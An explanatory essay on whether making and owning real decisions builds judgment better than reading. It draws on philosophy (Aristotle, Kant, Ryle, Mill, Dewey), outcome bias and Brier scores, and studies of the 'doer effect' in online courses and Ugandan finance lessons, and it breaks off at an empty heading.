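# Learning by Doing Versus Learning by Reading: Does Owning the Outcomes of Decisions Build Judgment?

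## What does it mean to own a decision and its outcome?

Learning by doing, in decision-making, means getting better at decisions by making real ones and living with the consequences. Many managers and investors believe that good judgment comes mainly from this, and that reading about other people's decisions cannot replace it. The belief matters for how business schools, hospitals and armies train people, because reading takes few resources, while mistakes in real decisions can do serious harm.

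In the spring of 1992, Steve Jobs, then running the computer company NeXT, told students at MIT's Sloan School of Management that consultants recommend things and leave. Relihan, in *Steve Jobs talks consultants, hiring, and leaving Apple in unearthed 1992 talk*, quotes him as saying that someone who never owns anything for a few years, and never collects "scar tissue for the mistakes", learns "a fraction of what one can". Jobs compared a consultant's knowledge of a company to a picture of a banana, which can be accurate even if the consultant has never tasted one. The transcript in *Notes* (2021) shows that he objected to consultants owning neither the results nor the implementation, though he offered no evidence beyond his own career.

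Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a Wall Street trader turned essayist, goes further in *Skin in the Game* (2018; Penguin paperback, 2019). He argues that knowledge depends on exposure to the real world and on suffering the consequences when things go badly, and that passing the risk to somebody else "impedes learning". He mainly criticises commentators who urged the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the removal of Libya's leader in 2011, and who suffered none of the consequences. But contrary to the usual reading of his book, Taleb also says that individuals do not learn very much from mistakes, their own or other people's. He says the system improves because it removes the people who make them. Flying, for example, can become safer because bad pilots die in crashes. This kind of selection could improve a system even if owning decisions taught nobody anything.

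Charan, a veteran adviser to company boards, says in his short essay *Judgment Is Learned, Not Taught* that judgment grows through successes and mistakes, but only if people look back and ask what happened, why, and what they missed. He thinks that people who don't do this repeat their mistakes. Philosophers since Aristotle have argued for versions of the claim that experience builds judgment, but testing it requires more exact terms than any of these writers use.

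### Judgment, and why a good decision can end badly

Andrew Likierman, a former dean of London Business School who drew on more than 800 interviews for his book on judgment, complains in London Business School's *The secrets of better judgement* that writers on decision-making have not agreed on what the word means. In *The Elements of Good Judgment*, he defines it as a capacity to combine personal qualities with knowledge and experience when forming opinions and making decisions. Because this definition makes experience part of judgment, no experiment could test whether judgment requires experience. A more useful definition is the ability to choose well under uncertainty when no rule settles the choice, which leaves open where the ability comes from.

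Writers disagree about whether choosing well requires a good outcome. In a definition that appears in Managing Research Library's *judgment*, the leadership writers Noel Tichy and Warren Bennis define good judgments as wise, well-informed decisions that "produce the desired outcomes". Decision analysts, who study how to make choices using explicit probabilities and values, reject the requirement about outcomes. Ronald Howard, a pioneer of the field, told Stanford Engineering that nobody can judge a decision by its outcome.

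*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a case that shows why the analysts are right. A 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes chest pain and has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. If death in surgery means zero further years and survival means fifteen, the operation offers an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 further years, compared with ten without it. It is therefore a sound choice for a man who values a longer life and less pain. The decision was just as sound for the eight in every hundred patients who die from the operation as for those who survive, because all hundred faced the same odds.

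People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate a physician's decision to operate on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the test with 692 people, each of whom read only one version of the story. The gap in ratings between success and failure was large, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, and it was still 0.64 among participants who said that outcomes should not count. People probably judge their own decisions the same way, and someone who owns a decision has only its outcome to go on unless somebody also reviews the reasoning.

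Outcomes are still informative, though more about the next decision than the last one. People can learn from an outcome when they didn't know the odds and will face similar choices again. Baron and Hershey give the example of drawing from a deck of cards. A player learns something from each draw if they don't know how many cards are red, but nothing if they know the deck is ordinary and put each card back.

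### The parts of ownership, and why each might teach

Owning a decision means making it, staying to see its result, and bearing some of the gain or loss. In everyday work, people can do some of these without the others. An emergency doctor who decides to send a patient to a ward may never hear how that decision turned out. A financial journalist watches a takeover without making any of the decisions or risking any money. Shareholders gain or lose from choices that executives make. The decision-maker's stake is the gain or loss, which may be money, standing or responsibility. Outcome feedback is news of how a decision turned out, not of whether the reasoning was sound.

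Choosing might teach people because it forces them to make a prediction. A manager who hires one candidate over another has predicted who will do better, and she may turn out to be wrong. Someone reading a case study often already knows the ending, which distorts their memory of how uncertain things were. Baron and Hershey recount that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found in 1975 that people who had learned an outcome gave it higher odds than people who had not. This is a decent argument for predicting an outcome before learning it, but a weaker one for owning the decision, since a reader can also write down a guess before reading the ending.

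Choosing also exposes a person's own errors. A manager can read in a book on hiring that interviewers overrate confident talkers, but not whether she does so herself. She can learn that from the people she has hired, if she has made enough hires. Watching a colleague's mistakes does not help much, because the colleague may have different weaknesses.

One reason to stay and see the result of a decision is to learn about execution. *Steve Jobs, AI, and the Problem of Analysis Without Ownership*, an Unmitigated Risk blog post that applies Jobs's remark to advice from AI systems, argues that an owner discovers what happens when a recommendation runs into budgets, office politics and missed deadlines. For example, a reorganisation can look right on a slide but fail because two department heads will not speak to each other. An adviser who has already left never finds out, and recommends the same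 thing to the next client. This seems to be what Jobs meant by owning the implementation, and it is probably the hardest part to learn from a book, though a candid account of a failed project would convey some of it.

Some argue that having a stake matters because people pay closer attention when they stand to lose something. According to the same blog post, ownership makes people careful. But people can be careful without learning. Someone might check the figures three times because her bonus depends on them and still not know how to decide better next time.

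### How an outcome changes an estimate

Psychologists often describe learning from results with one simple rule:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The part in brackets is the surprise, the difference between what happened and what the learner expected. The learning rate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the learner's expectation changes in response. For example, a manager has started hiring career changers and wants to know how often they work out. She begins with a guess of 0.50 and a learning rate of 0.2. A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

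| Hire | Outcome | Old estimate | Surprise | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Success (1) | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.60 |
| Second | Failure (0) | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.60 − 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.48 |
| Third | Success (1) | 0.48 | +0.52 | 0.48 + 0.2 × 0.52 = 0.584 |

After three hires, and perhaps two years of waiting to see how they did, her estimate has moved from 0.50 to 0.584. Her starting guess still has just over half the weight in that estimate, because each step keeps 80% of what came before and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. The source of that guess therefore matters a good deal, and it may well have been reading. With a learning rate of 0.5 she would depend less on her starting guess, but her estimate would swing from 0.75 to 0.375 to about 0.69, as much because of luck as anything else.

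The rule has no term for who made the decision or who bears the consequences. A colleague who began at 0.50, used the same learning rate and watched the same three hires would also finish at 0.584. If ownership helps, it must change one of the quantities in the rule. Committing to a choice might give the owner a definite old estimate to compare with the outcome. Having a stake might raise her learning rate, which helps only if the rate was too low. Staying on might let her see outcomes that an adviser never sees. Ownership could also distort these quantities, for instance if she protects her pride by dismissing a failed hire as bad luck and leaving her estimate unchanged.

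Everyone who learns this way sees only the results of the options they chose. The manager sees how the people she hired turned out, but not how the people she rejected would have done. If her first two career changers had failed and she had stopped hiring career changers, her low estimate of them would have stayed low whether or not it was correct.

### Measuring whether judgment has improved

Since single outcomes are poor evidence, researchers need a measure that works across many decisions. One is calibration, the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated manager gives each of many candidates a 70% chance of success, about 70% of them succeed. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives an early example of poor calibration. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau sorted 85 rain forecasts by their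 stated probability. When forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. If it rains on three days in ten, someone who says "30%" every morning has perfect calibration and cannot tell one day from another. The score that now bears Brier's name rewards both qualities. It takes the gap between the forecast and what happened (1 or 0), squares it, and averages the squares, so lower is better. Suppose a manager gives one new hire an 80% chance of success and another 60%. The first succeeds and the second fails. Her squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, and her Brier score is their average, 0.20. A colleague who was certain that both would succeed scores (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.50. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, as University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*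 points out, so 0.25 is a handy mark for a forecaster who commits to nothing. (Brier's own version adds up the errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles every score and makes 2 the worst possible.)

The score squares each error so that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. If a manager believes that a hire has a 70% chance of success and says so, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she rounds up to certainty, she can expect a worse score of 0.30. Brier designed the score this way because he worried that forecasters would otherwise try to improve their scores by misreporting what they thought. The score measures only part of judgment. It doesn't cover whether a person thought of the right options or wanted sensible things, but experimenters can use it to test whether someone's forecasts improved after deciding, watching or reading.

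### Isolating ownership

Comparing people who have made decisions for years with people who have only read about such decisions would not isolate the effect of ownership, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Suppose that veteran hiring managers outscored graduate students who knew the research on hiring. The veterans' firms promoted them, perhaps because they already had good judgment, and colleagues who hired badly may have lost the job, which is the filter Taleb describes. The veterans have also seen many more candidates, know the company, and have probably read about hiring too. Jobs's comparison has the same problem. A consultant sees many companies briefly and an employee sees one for years, so a difference between them could come entirely from time spent on the problem.

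Randomly assigning people to decide or to read deals with the selection problem, but those who decide still see results that those who read do not. A yoked experiment gives both groups the same information. It pairs participants and randomly makes one the doer and the other the observer. For example, the doer picks a job candidate and sees how the hire turns out. The observer sees the same candidates, pick and result, in the same order, but chooses nothing. After perhaps forty rounds, both choose among new candidates on their own. Since they have seen the same evidence, if doers now choose better on average, the act of choosing is the likely cause.

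Small changes to the design can test the other parts of ownership. Experimenters can vary the stake by paying some doers according to their results and others a flat fee. They can also hide the results from some doers, or ask observers to predict each result before it appears. If predicting closes the gap between observers and doers, then the gap came from prediction rather than from making the choice.

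Identical evidence is not always equally useful, though. A doer who suspects that career changers struggle can hire two more to find out, while her observer, who may have a different question, sees only the evidence her choices produce. This could explain some of any advantage doers have. Most such experiments also last about an hour and put a few dollars at risk, whereas Jobs was talking about years. Laboratory results, whether or not they favor doers, are better evidence about choosing than about carrying a decision through a company and staying for the consequences.

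## Why would judgment be hard to learn from books?

Long before anyone ran experiments on the question, philosophers argued that people cannot learn judgment from books. They gave quite different reasons, several of which have little to do with owning decisions.

### Aristotle on particulars

The oldest of these arguments comes from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written around 350 BC. Aristotle says that young people can become good geometers, but that nobody expects them to have practical wisdom, his term for the ability to deliberate well about what to do. A student can grasp geometry in the abstract, but practical wisdom also requires familiarity with particular people, things and situations, and the young have not lived long enough to meet many of them.

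Aristotle says that someone who knows that light meats are healthy, but not which meats are light, will feed people less well than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. A cookbook could solve that problem by listing the light meats. The difficulty is greater when nobody can list the cases in advance. A hiring manager may have read that she should avoid people who blame others for their failures. When a candidate says his last project failed because a supplier went bankrupt, she has to work out whether he is making an excuse or stating a fact. Aristotle thinks people do this by a kind of perception, like seeing that a shape is a triangle.

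At the end of the same work, Aristotle applies the point to medical textbooks. He says that studying them does not seem to turn anyone into a doctor, even though they set out treatments for different types of patient. Experienced people find them useful, but beginners get nothing from them. On this view, people should gain experience first and can then learn from reading.

Aristotle never says that experience has to come from making one's own decisions. Someone who spent twenty years at a good doctor's side would also have seen many particular cases. Books can also record the opinions of experienced people, and Aristotle advises listening to such people even when they cannot prove what they say, because experience has "given them an eye".

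### Kant's regress

Aristotle thought that general knowledge was often not enough. Immanuel Kant argued that it never could be. In *The Analytic of Principles*, part of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he defines judgment as the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule. This is narrower than choosing well under uncertainty, but people need it in order to choose well. His argument runs as follows, with the hiring manager added as an example:

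1. A rule gives an instruction for cases of a certain kind. The manager's rule is "Do not hire people who blame others for their failures."
2. To follow it, she must decide whether the case in front of her is of that kind. Does the candidate who mentions his supplier's bankruptcy count as blaming others?
3. Suppose she settles this with a second rule: "It does not count if the other party really was at fault."
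4. That rule also covers cases of a certain kind, so she must decide whether this is one of them. Was the supplier at fault if the candidate had ignored warnings about its finances?
5. A third rule would raise the same difficulty, and so would every rule after it.
6. If applying a rule always took another rule, she could therefore never apply any rule at all.
7. People do apply rules, so at some point they do it without a further rule. The ability to do this is judgment.

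Kant concludes that judgment is "a peculiar talent which can be practised only, and cannot be taught". He says a physician or a judge may know the rules of the profession well enough to teach them and still misapply them. He suggests that such a person may lack natural talent, or may not have had enough training through "examples and actual practice".

### Ryle and Polanyi on knowing how

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle extended the regress from rules to intelligent action in general. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) argues against the idea that acting intelligently means considering some truth and then acting on it. Considering a truth is itself something people do well or badly. If doing it well required considering another truth well first, nobody could ever start. Ryle therefore distinguishes knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something, and argues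 that no collection of facts is equivalent to knowing how.

Ryle imagines a strong chess player who tells a weak one every rule and tactical tip she can think of. The weak player memorises them all but may still play badly, because he doesn't notice which tip fits the position or can't see how to use it. Another tip about when to use the others would leave him with the same problem. Ryle says this player has knowledge the way a museum has objects, but needs knowledge he can use, as in a workshop.

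Ryle also thinks that a person can give good advice about how to behave without knowing how to behave, or know how to behave without being able to give good advice, because advising takes skills of its own, such as generalizing and getting people to listen. If the same is true in business, a consultant of the kind Jobs complained about could give a company good advice without being able to run it, and an experienced owner might run it well without being able to explain how.

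Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that experts struggle to write down what they know because people know more than they can tell. Most of us can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to find it. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. An interviewer may likewise sense that a candidate is hiding something but be unable to say what she noticed, so she can't put it in a book.

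But people can gain tacit knowledge without owning decisions. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi describes a medical student learning to read chest X-rays. At first the student can't see anything the radiologist is talking about, but after some weeks of listening and looking at new pictures, he begins to. He learns by looking at many cases while an expert tells him what is in them, without treating anyone or bearing any consequences.

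### What the regress leaves open

Kant's regress argument shows that applying rules takes some ability that is not itself a rule, but it doesn't show where that ability comes from. Kant thought people were largely born with it. He wrote that a lack of judgment is what people ordinarily call stupidity and that it has no remedy. If he was right, someone without the talent could own decisions for thirty years without improving much.

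The regress also doesn't explain why judgment should be harder to learn from books than other subjects. Ryle borrows a story from Lewis Carroll about a pupil who understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion, but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this and still can't see it, and further statements of the same sort don't help. So the regress applies to logic and mathematics just as it does to hiring. Yet many students learn geometry from a textbook, by working through the exercises and checking their answers at the back.

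Aristotle's point about particulars explains the difference better. The exercises in a geometry book closely resemble the problems a student will meet later, and the answers at the back are correct. A book on hiring can't have an answer key, because candidates differ in ways no author foresaw, and often nobody finds out what the right answer was. This is also a problem for people trying to learn from their own decisions.

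Books contain examples as well as rules. Kant says the one great benefit of examples is that they sharpen judgment, which is roughly the assumption behind the case method in business schools. But he warns that examples seldom fit a rule exactly, and that people who rely on them get used to treating rules as formulas without understanding the principle. He calls examples the "go-cart" of judgment, meaning the wheeled frame that held toddlers up while they learned to walk. His warning applies equally to a manager's own past, because the three career changers she has hired are also only a few examples.

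The regress also applies to lessons from experience once someone puts them into words. A manager whose confident new hire turns out badly may conclude that she should distrust confident people. Learning this rule from experience doesn't make it any easier to apply, because she still needs judgment to tell which people it covers.

Ryle recommends a way of teaching that falls between reading and owning decisions. He says that people learn methods through exercises, corrected by criticism and inspired by examples and precepts. He compares maxims to banisters for toddlers because they help people who are still learning. He also separates training from drill. Drill teaches a recruit to march in step without thinking, while training teaches him to recognize and correct mistakes in shooting or reading a map. This learning requires practice and mostly requires a teacher, but the recruit doesn't have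 to face the consequences of his mistakes in a real war.

### Is knowing how just another kind of knowing that?

Stanley and Williamson (2001) argue in *Knowing How* that Ryle was wrong to separate knowing how from knowing that, and that knowing how to do something is simply knowing a certain kind of fact. If they are right, the case against books might look weaker.

Part of their case comes from grammar, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains. If Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper, she knows a true answer to the question of where she could find one. "Mary knows how to swim" has the same form, so it should mean that she knows a true answer to the question of how she could swim. That is, there is some way of swimming that she knows is a way for her to swim.

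Defenders of this view reply that Ryle's regress starts only if using a fact always takes a separate, deliberate act of considering it. The philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that people leaving a room use their knowledge that turning the knob and pushing will open the door, without stopping to consider it.

Brian Weatherson revived the regress in 2017 in a form that avoids this reply. People can bring a fact to bear automatically and still do it intelligently or stupidly, for instance by hitting on a maxim that does or doesn't suit the situation. If doing it intelligently takes know-how, and know-how is just knowledge of more facts, the regress starts again. Defenders of that view can answer that hitting on the right maxim is evidence of a person's know-how but isn't guided by it. This may rescue the definition, but it doesn't explain why the right maxim occurs to one chess player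 and not to another, which a teacher would want to know.

A more familiar objection concerns a man who cannot swim. His instructor points to someone in the pool and says, truly, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The man believes her, so he now knows that this is a way he could swim, but he still doesn't know how to swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that he doesn't know this fact "under a practical mode of presentation", which means roughly that he doesn't grasp the way of swimming as something to carry out.

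If they are right, knowing how is a kind of factual knowledge, so we can't dismiss books just because judgment is a kind of knowing how. A book might well contain the relevant facts, but the reader, like the man at the pool, could hold them in a form he can't act on. Carlotta Pavese, who has developed this side of the debate, compares a practical grasp of a task to a computer program, which breaks the task into steps the machine can already execute. On this account, learners need time and practice to acquire that grasp. Those who can already carry out the steps should get more from written instructions than those who can't, which is close to what Aristotle said about medical textbooks. A manager who interviews people every week can read about a better way to check references and use it the next day, but someone who has never interviewed anyone may not know what to do with it.

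Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that Stanley and Williamson's practical clause does not solve the swimming problem. John Koethe worries that the clause assumes what it should explain, because grasping a way of swimming "practically" may just mean knowing how to swim. Stanley later suggested dropping the clause and requiring the swimmer to know a way she could swim in her present physical state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample that it credits to Glick. Mary, a skilled swimmer, loses her memory of how she swims, though her body is unchanged. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim now, which is the fact Stanley requires, but she would still drown.

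The dispute probably matters less for teaching than for the theory of knowledge. Stanley and Williamson (2017), in *Skill*, say that knowledge depends on skill. A wine-taster, for example, knows that a wine is a Bordeaux through her skill at tasting. Similarly, a manager knows that a candidate is being evasive through her skill at noticing such things, and both sides could agree that she had to develop that skill. Swimming may also be an unfair comparison, since deciding whom to hire takes no special control of the body. A book might give a manager more of what she needs than it would give a swimmer.

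### Mill and Dewey on choosing and its consequences

John Stuart Mill's argument that people must decide things for themselves doesn't depend on the regress. In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that people exercise their powers of perception and judgment "only in making a choice". Someone who does a thing because it is the custom gets no practice in telling what is best, even if the custom is good. Mill compares these powers to muscles, which improve only with use. A person who plans her own life has to observe, foresee what might happen, gather information, decide, and stick to the decision.

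Mill objects to copying, not to reading. He says nobody denies that the young should learn what human experience has already established, but an adult then has to find out which parts of that experience apply to his own circumstances. Mill also says that a person should be free to act on his opinions "at his own cost". He means this as a limit on freedom, to protect other people. Although it sounds like an early version of skin in the game, he doesn't claim that bearing the consequences teaches anybody anything.

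Mill's comparison of judgment to muscles has a weakness. Lifting a weight makes a person stronger even if nobody measures the result. But someone who has chosen badly for ten years without finding out may have become quicker and more confident without getting any better at choosing. Mill's argument is incomplete without an explanation of how people discover that they were wrong.

The American philosopher John Dewey gave one reason in *Experience and Thinking*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916). He held that experience has an active side, trying something, and a passive side, undergoing the consequences, and that people learn only when they connect the two. A child who sticks a finger into a flame has not had an experience, in Dewey's sense, until the child connects the movement with the pain. Dewey thought that "an ounce of experience is better than a ton of theory", because people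 can't properly grasp a theory they have never connected with experience.

This is the closest any of these philosophers comes to Jobs's view. A consultant who recommends a plan and leaves has tried something without undergoing the result. But a flame is unusually easy to learn from, because it hurts at once and every time, and the cause is obvious. If a new hire leaves after eighteen months, the manager may have chosen badly, the hire's supervisor may have been unbearable, or another firm may have offered more money. Dewey saw part of this difficulty. He says people learn from trial and error that an action and a result go together, but not how, so they are at a loss when conditions change. He wanted them to work out what connects the action to the result, and reading could help with that.

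Writing during the First World War, Dewey compares people caught up in the fighting with an onlooker in a neutral country who follows the news. The onlooker can also think about the war, provided he treats each report as a sign of what may happen next and cares, at least in imagination, how it turns out. Dewey says the same of a historian writing after the war. If Dewey is right, a reader could get much of the benefit of taking part from a case study that withholds the ending, as long as she cares how it ends.

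The general has a more urgent reason to think, because his fate depends on the result. But Dewey warns that a general who lets his hopes affect how he sees the situation will surely miscalculate. Having a stake in the outcome motivates people to think hard but also biases their thinking, and Dewey had no evidence about which effect is larger.

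## Does practice with feedback teach more than reading?

Ryle and Dewey both thought that people learn by trying things and finding out where they went wrong, but neither measured it. Online courses have made this much easier to measure, because the software records every page a student opens and every exercise she attempts. Researchers can compare students who mostly read with students who mostly practised, which here means answering questions and learning at once whether the answers were right.

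### The doer effect

In *Learning is Not a Spectator Sport* (2015), Koedinger, McLaughlin and colleagues studied a free twelve-week introductory psychology course from Georgia Tech. Students could watch lectures, read web pages, and do short exercises that offered hints and immediate feedback. The course had eleven quizzes worth ten points each and a final exam with 40 questions. Of the 27,720 people who registered, 1,154 took the final, and the researchers had records of reading and exercises for 939 of them.

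The researchers called a student a "doer" if she started more exercises than the median student, and defined "readers" and "watchers" in the same way. Doers averaged about 94 points on the quizzes even if they read and watched little. Students who did few exercises but read or watched a lot averaged about 80, and students who did little of anything averaged 62. The researchers named this pattern the doer effect.

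Doing exercises had a smaller advantage on the final exam. Students who did many exercises but read and watched little scored 26.7 out of 40, those who read and watched a lot but did few exercises scored about 26, and those who did a lot of all three scored 28.7. The advantage was probably smaller partly because practice helps most on tests that resemble it. The quiz questions came from the same Carnegie Mellon courseware as the exercises, while the Georgia Tech professor wrote the final. The professor may also have asked about things that only the lectures covered.

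### What "six times" measures

The best-known number from this research is that doing has six times the effect of reading. Koedinger and colleagues got it using a program that searches for cause-and-effect diagrams consistent with a set of correlations. In the diagram it produced, a student who did one standard deviation more exercises scored 0.44 standard deviations higher on the quizzes. (A standard deviation measures how much students typically differ from the average.) The figures for reading and watching videos were both about 0.065, which makes the effect of doing a little under seven times as large.

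*Is there an explicit learning bias?* (Carvalho, McLaughlin and Koedinger, 2017) gives enough detail on 783 students from the same course to express these relationships in quiz points. One standard deviation was about 265 exercises, 210 pages of reading, or 18 quiz points. Doing 265 more exercises was associated with scoring about eight points higher out of 110, and reading 210 more pages with scoring about one point higher.

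The "six times" comparison leaves out a possible indirect effect of reading. In the same diagram, students who read more also did more exercises, with a coefficient of 0.39. If reading led them to do more exercises, it raised quiz scores indirectly by 0.39 × 0.44 = 0.17, on top of its direct effect of 0.065. Its total effect would then be about 0.24, and doing would have less than twice the effect of reading. The researchers point out that this link may only reflect the placement of the exercises on the same pages as the text. But the "six times" figure relies on the same diagram, so anyone who accepts that figure should also accept the link between reading and exercises.

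The figure compares typical differences between students in the number of pages read and exercises done. These differences could take very different amounts of time, so the figure doesn't mean that an hour of exercises is worth six hours of reading. Carvalho and colleagues repeated the analysis using time instead of the number of pages and exercises, and added a computing course with 2,261 students.

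| Course and test | One SD more time doing | One SD more time reading | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, quizzes | 0.39 | 0.11 | 3.5 |
| Psychology, final exam | 0.19 | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| Computing, quizzes | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.7 |
| Computing, final grade | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.9 |

On the computing quizzes, reading time was the better predictor. These ratios are also not hourly rates, because in the psychology course one standard deviation was about 12 hours of exercises but 90 hours of reading. Converting the quiz result to hours would make an hour of exercises about 25 times as effective as an hour of reading, which is hard to believe. The likely cause is inaccurate time records. Koedinger and colleagues estimated that students in this course spent 25 hours reading on average, while Carvalho and colleagues estimated 157. A page left open while a student makes dinner is recorded much like a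 page being read. Carvalho and colleagues trimmed the longest visits, but that only partly fixes the problem.

### Could diligence explain it?

Students chose how many exercises to do, and the more motivated ones probably did more and would have scored well anyway. Reich (2015), in *Science*, made the same criticism of research on online courses in general, remarking that nobody needs trillions of logged events "to demonstrate that effort is correlated with achievement".

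In *Is the doer effect a causal relationship?* (2016), Koedinger and colleagues tried to answer the objection by looking at each unit of a course separately. The idea is to fit an equation of roughly this form:

score on a unit = a + b × practice in that unit + c × practice in other units + the same two terms for reading and for watching

Suppose two students each do 200 exercises, but Ana does most of hers in the unit on memory and Ben does most of his in the unit on personality. If doing exercises is only a sign of diligence, practice in a unit should predict scores on that unit no better than practice in other units does. If students learn from the exercises, Ana should do better on memory and Ben on personality. Koedinger and colleagues found that practice within a unit predicted scores on that unit better than practice in the units before or after it. Across four courses and more than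 12,500 students, they again estimated the effect of doing at about six times that of reading.

This rules out general diligence as the whole explanation, but not interest in a particular topic. Ana may do more exercises on memory because the topic fascinates her, and she may also learn more about it by thinking about it outside the course.

*The Doer Effect* (Johnson and Van Campenhout, 2021) reports the same analysis for 3,120 macroeconomics students at an online university. Practice in a unit predicted how students did on that unit's questions in the final exam, after accounting for practice in other units. The exam was separate from the courseware, so familiarity with the style of the questions is a less likely explanation for the result. A later replication covered 18,546 students in seven courses.

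Johnson and Van Campenhout, who took part in both replications, work for VitalSource, which sells courseware with built-in exercises. In their slides, they conclude that practice causes learning and then turn to software that writes practice questions automatically. Acrobatiq's *The Doer Effect* (2024) uses the finding to promote another line of courseware. The Carnegie Mellon researchers also studied materials their own university had built. None of this makes the results wrong, but more replications by researchers without a product to sell would help.

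*Can Motivated Students Do More Activities?*, by Lekshmi-Narayanan, Asher and colleagues, did not find the effect with a different textbook, used by high school students learning the programming language Java. Students who did more exercises got further through the book but did not score higher on the final test. Only 92 students took both the first and final tests, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

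### Radio lessons in northern Uganda

Most of this evidence comes from students in rich countries who have computers. *Does the Doer Effect Exist Beyond WEIRD Populations?* (Butler, Borchers and colleagues, 2025) studied a course on simple machines for out-of-school young people in northern Uganda. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) The lectures aired on community radio, and learners answered multiple-choice questions through a text menu on basic mobile phones, choosing again until they found the right answer.

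Of 2,407 people who enrolled, 332 took the final exam, and the researchers had complete enough records for 234. One standard deviation more practice went with an exam score 0.38 standard deviations higher. Listening to the radio beforehand made no difference by itself, but it seemed to make practice more useful. In the researchers' model, the coefficient for practice was 0.42 for learners who listened an average amount, 0.60 for those one standard deviation above average, and 0.24 for those one standard deviation below.

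Carvalho and colleagues had found the opposite, that exercises helped most when students read less. The Ugandan learners may have needed the lectures more, since many had not finished secondary school and the phone menu could explain very little. The measure of listening was also crude, because learners only reported, yes or no, whether they had listened before a quiz.

### What happens without the lecture?

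Random assignment controls for differences in both diligence and interest. In *Practice with feedback versus lecture*, Asher, Sana and colleagues (2025) ran three online experiments with lessons on averages and on multiple regression, a method for estimating how several factors affect an outcome. Some participants got a lecture followed by practice, and others got only practice with feedback. The practice-only group learned about as much in less time, which made their learning at least 15% faster. An earlier conference paper on this work, *Students Can Learn More Efficiently When Lectures Are Replaced with Practice Opportunities*, estimated that they learned two to three times faster, so the size of the gain is not settled.

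Participants who got only a lecture did far worse than those who practised, according to The Learning Scientists' *Motivation Effects and Efficiency of Retrieval Practice over Lecture* (2025). The commentary also advises teachers to keep explaining things. The problems may have been fairly easy, and the result could differ with harder material or weaker students. For instance, beginners sometimes learn more from studying solved problems than from attempting problems themselves.

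But Asher and colleagues also found that practice without a lecture could reduce interest in the subject among less confident students, who had to attempt problems before anyone had explained them and got many wrong. Even if people learn from their mistakes, those who find early mistakes discouraging may still drop the subject.

Practice probably works partly because it makes people recall information, which psychologists call retrieval practice. Karpicke (2025) reports in *Retrieval-based learning* that it helps with complex material and in ordinary classrooms, as well as with word lists. A reader can get some of this benefit by closing the book and trying to remember what it said.

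Applying knowledge to new problems matters more for judgment than recalling it. *Conditions for Effective Learning Without Upfront Instruction*, a follow-up to the lecture experiments, tested both. It randomly assigned participants to a lecture or to practice with one of two kinds of feedback. In its first experiment, people who had the lecture scored 17 percentage points lower on memory than people who practised and received explanations, but they scored no lower on questions that required them to generalize.

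Stopping to ask what went wrong may not help people learn more from exercises, though Charan, the adviser to company boards, would expect it to. Carnegie Mellon University's *Reflection prompts can slow down learning, CMU study shows* (2026) reports that people who spent more time reflecting did not learn more, and sometimes learned less. An exercise with good feedback already tells the learner what she missed. A manager whose new hire has just resigned gets no such explanation, so reflection could still be worth her time.

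### A trial with money at the end of it

Kaiser and Menkhoff (2018), in *Active learning fosters financial behavior*, tested whether lessons change the decisions people make afterwards, which test scores don't measure. The study included 1,291 vendors in 83 rural markets in western Uganda. They randomly assigned 27 markets to an active lesson on personal finance, 28 to a lecture, and 28 to no lesson. Both lessons lasted about two hours, covered the same topics and had the same trainers. In the lecture, a trainer explained budgets, saving and loans with a flip chart. In the active lesson, vendors moved between five stations where they filled in a budget, sorted savings and investment options by risk and return, and discussed good and bad reasons to borrow.

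Six months later, vendors from the active lesson reported 21% more savings than those with no lesson. They had put about 30% more money into their businesses, and 31% of them had registered the business with the authorities, compared with 23% of those with no lesson. The lecture had no statistically significant effect on any of these.

When Kaiser and Menkhoff compared the two lessons directly, they could confirm a meaningful difference only for saving. The lecture group's investment also rose, by a little under half as much as the active group's, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Kaiser and Menkhoff also lost touch with 14% of the lecture group and 7% of the active group, although they report that adjusting for this doesn't change the overall findings.

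Kaiser and Menkhoff tentatively attribute the extra saving after the active lesson mainly to better self-control, and the extra investment to greater financial knowledge and confidence, although knowledge scores rose only slightly. The vendors had also talked to each other about their own finances, so practice may not explain all of the extra saving and investment.

Saving and investing more isn't always good judgment. In the published version, *Active Learning Improves Financial Education* (2022), Kaiser and Menkhoff report that late payment on loans rose by about 30% after both kinds of lesson. At a four-year follow-up, investment was 60% higher in the active group, though that estimate is very uncertain.

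### Can practice make people less biased?

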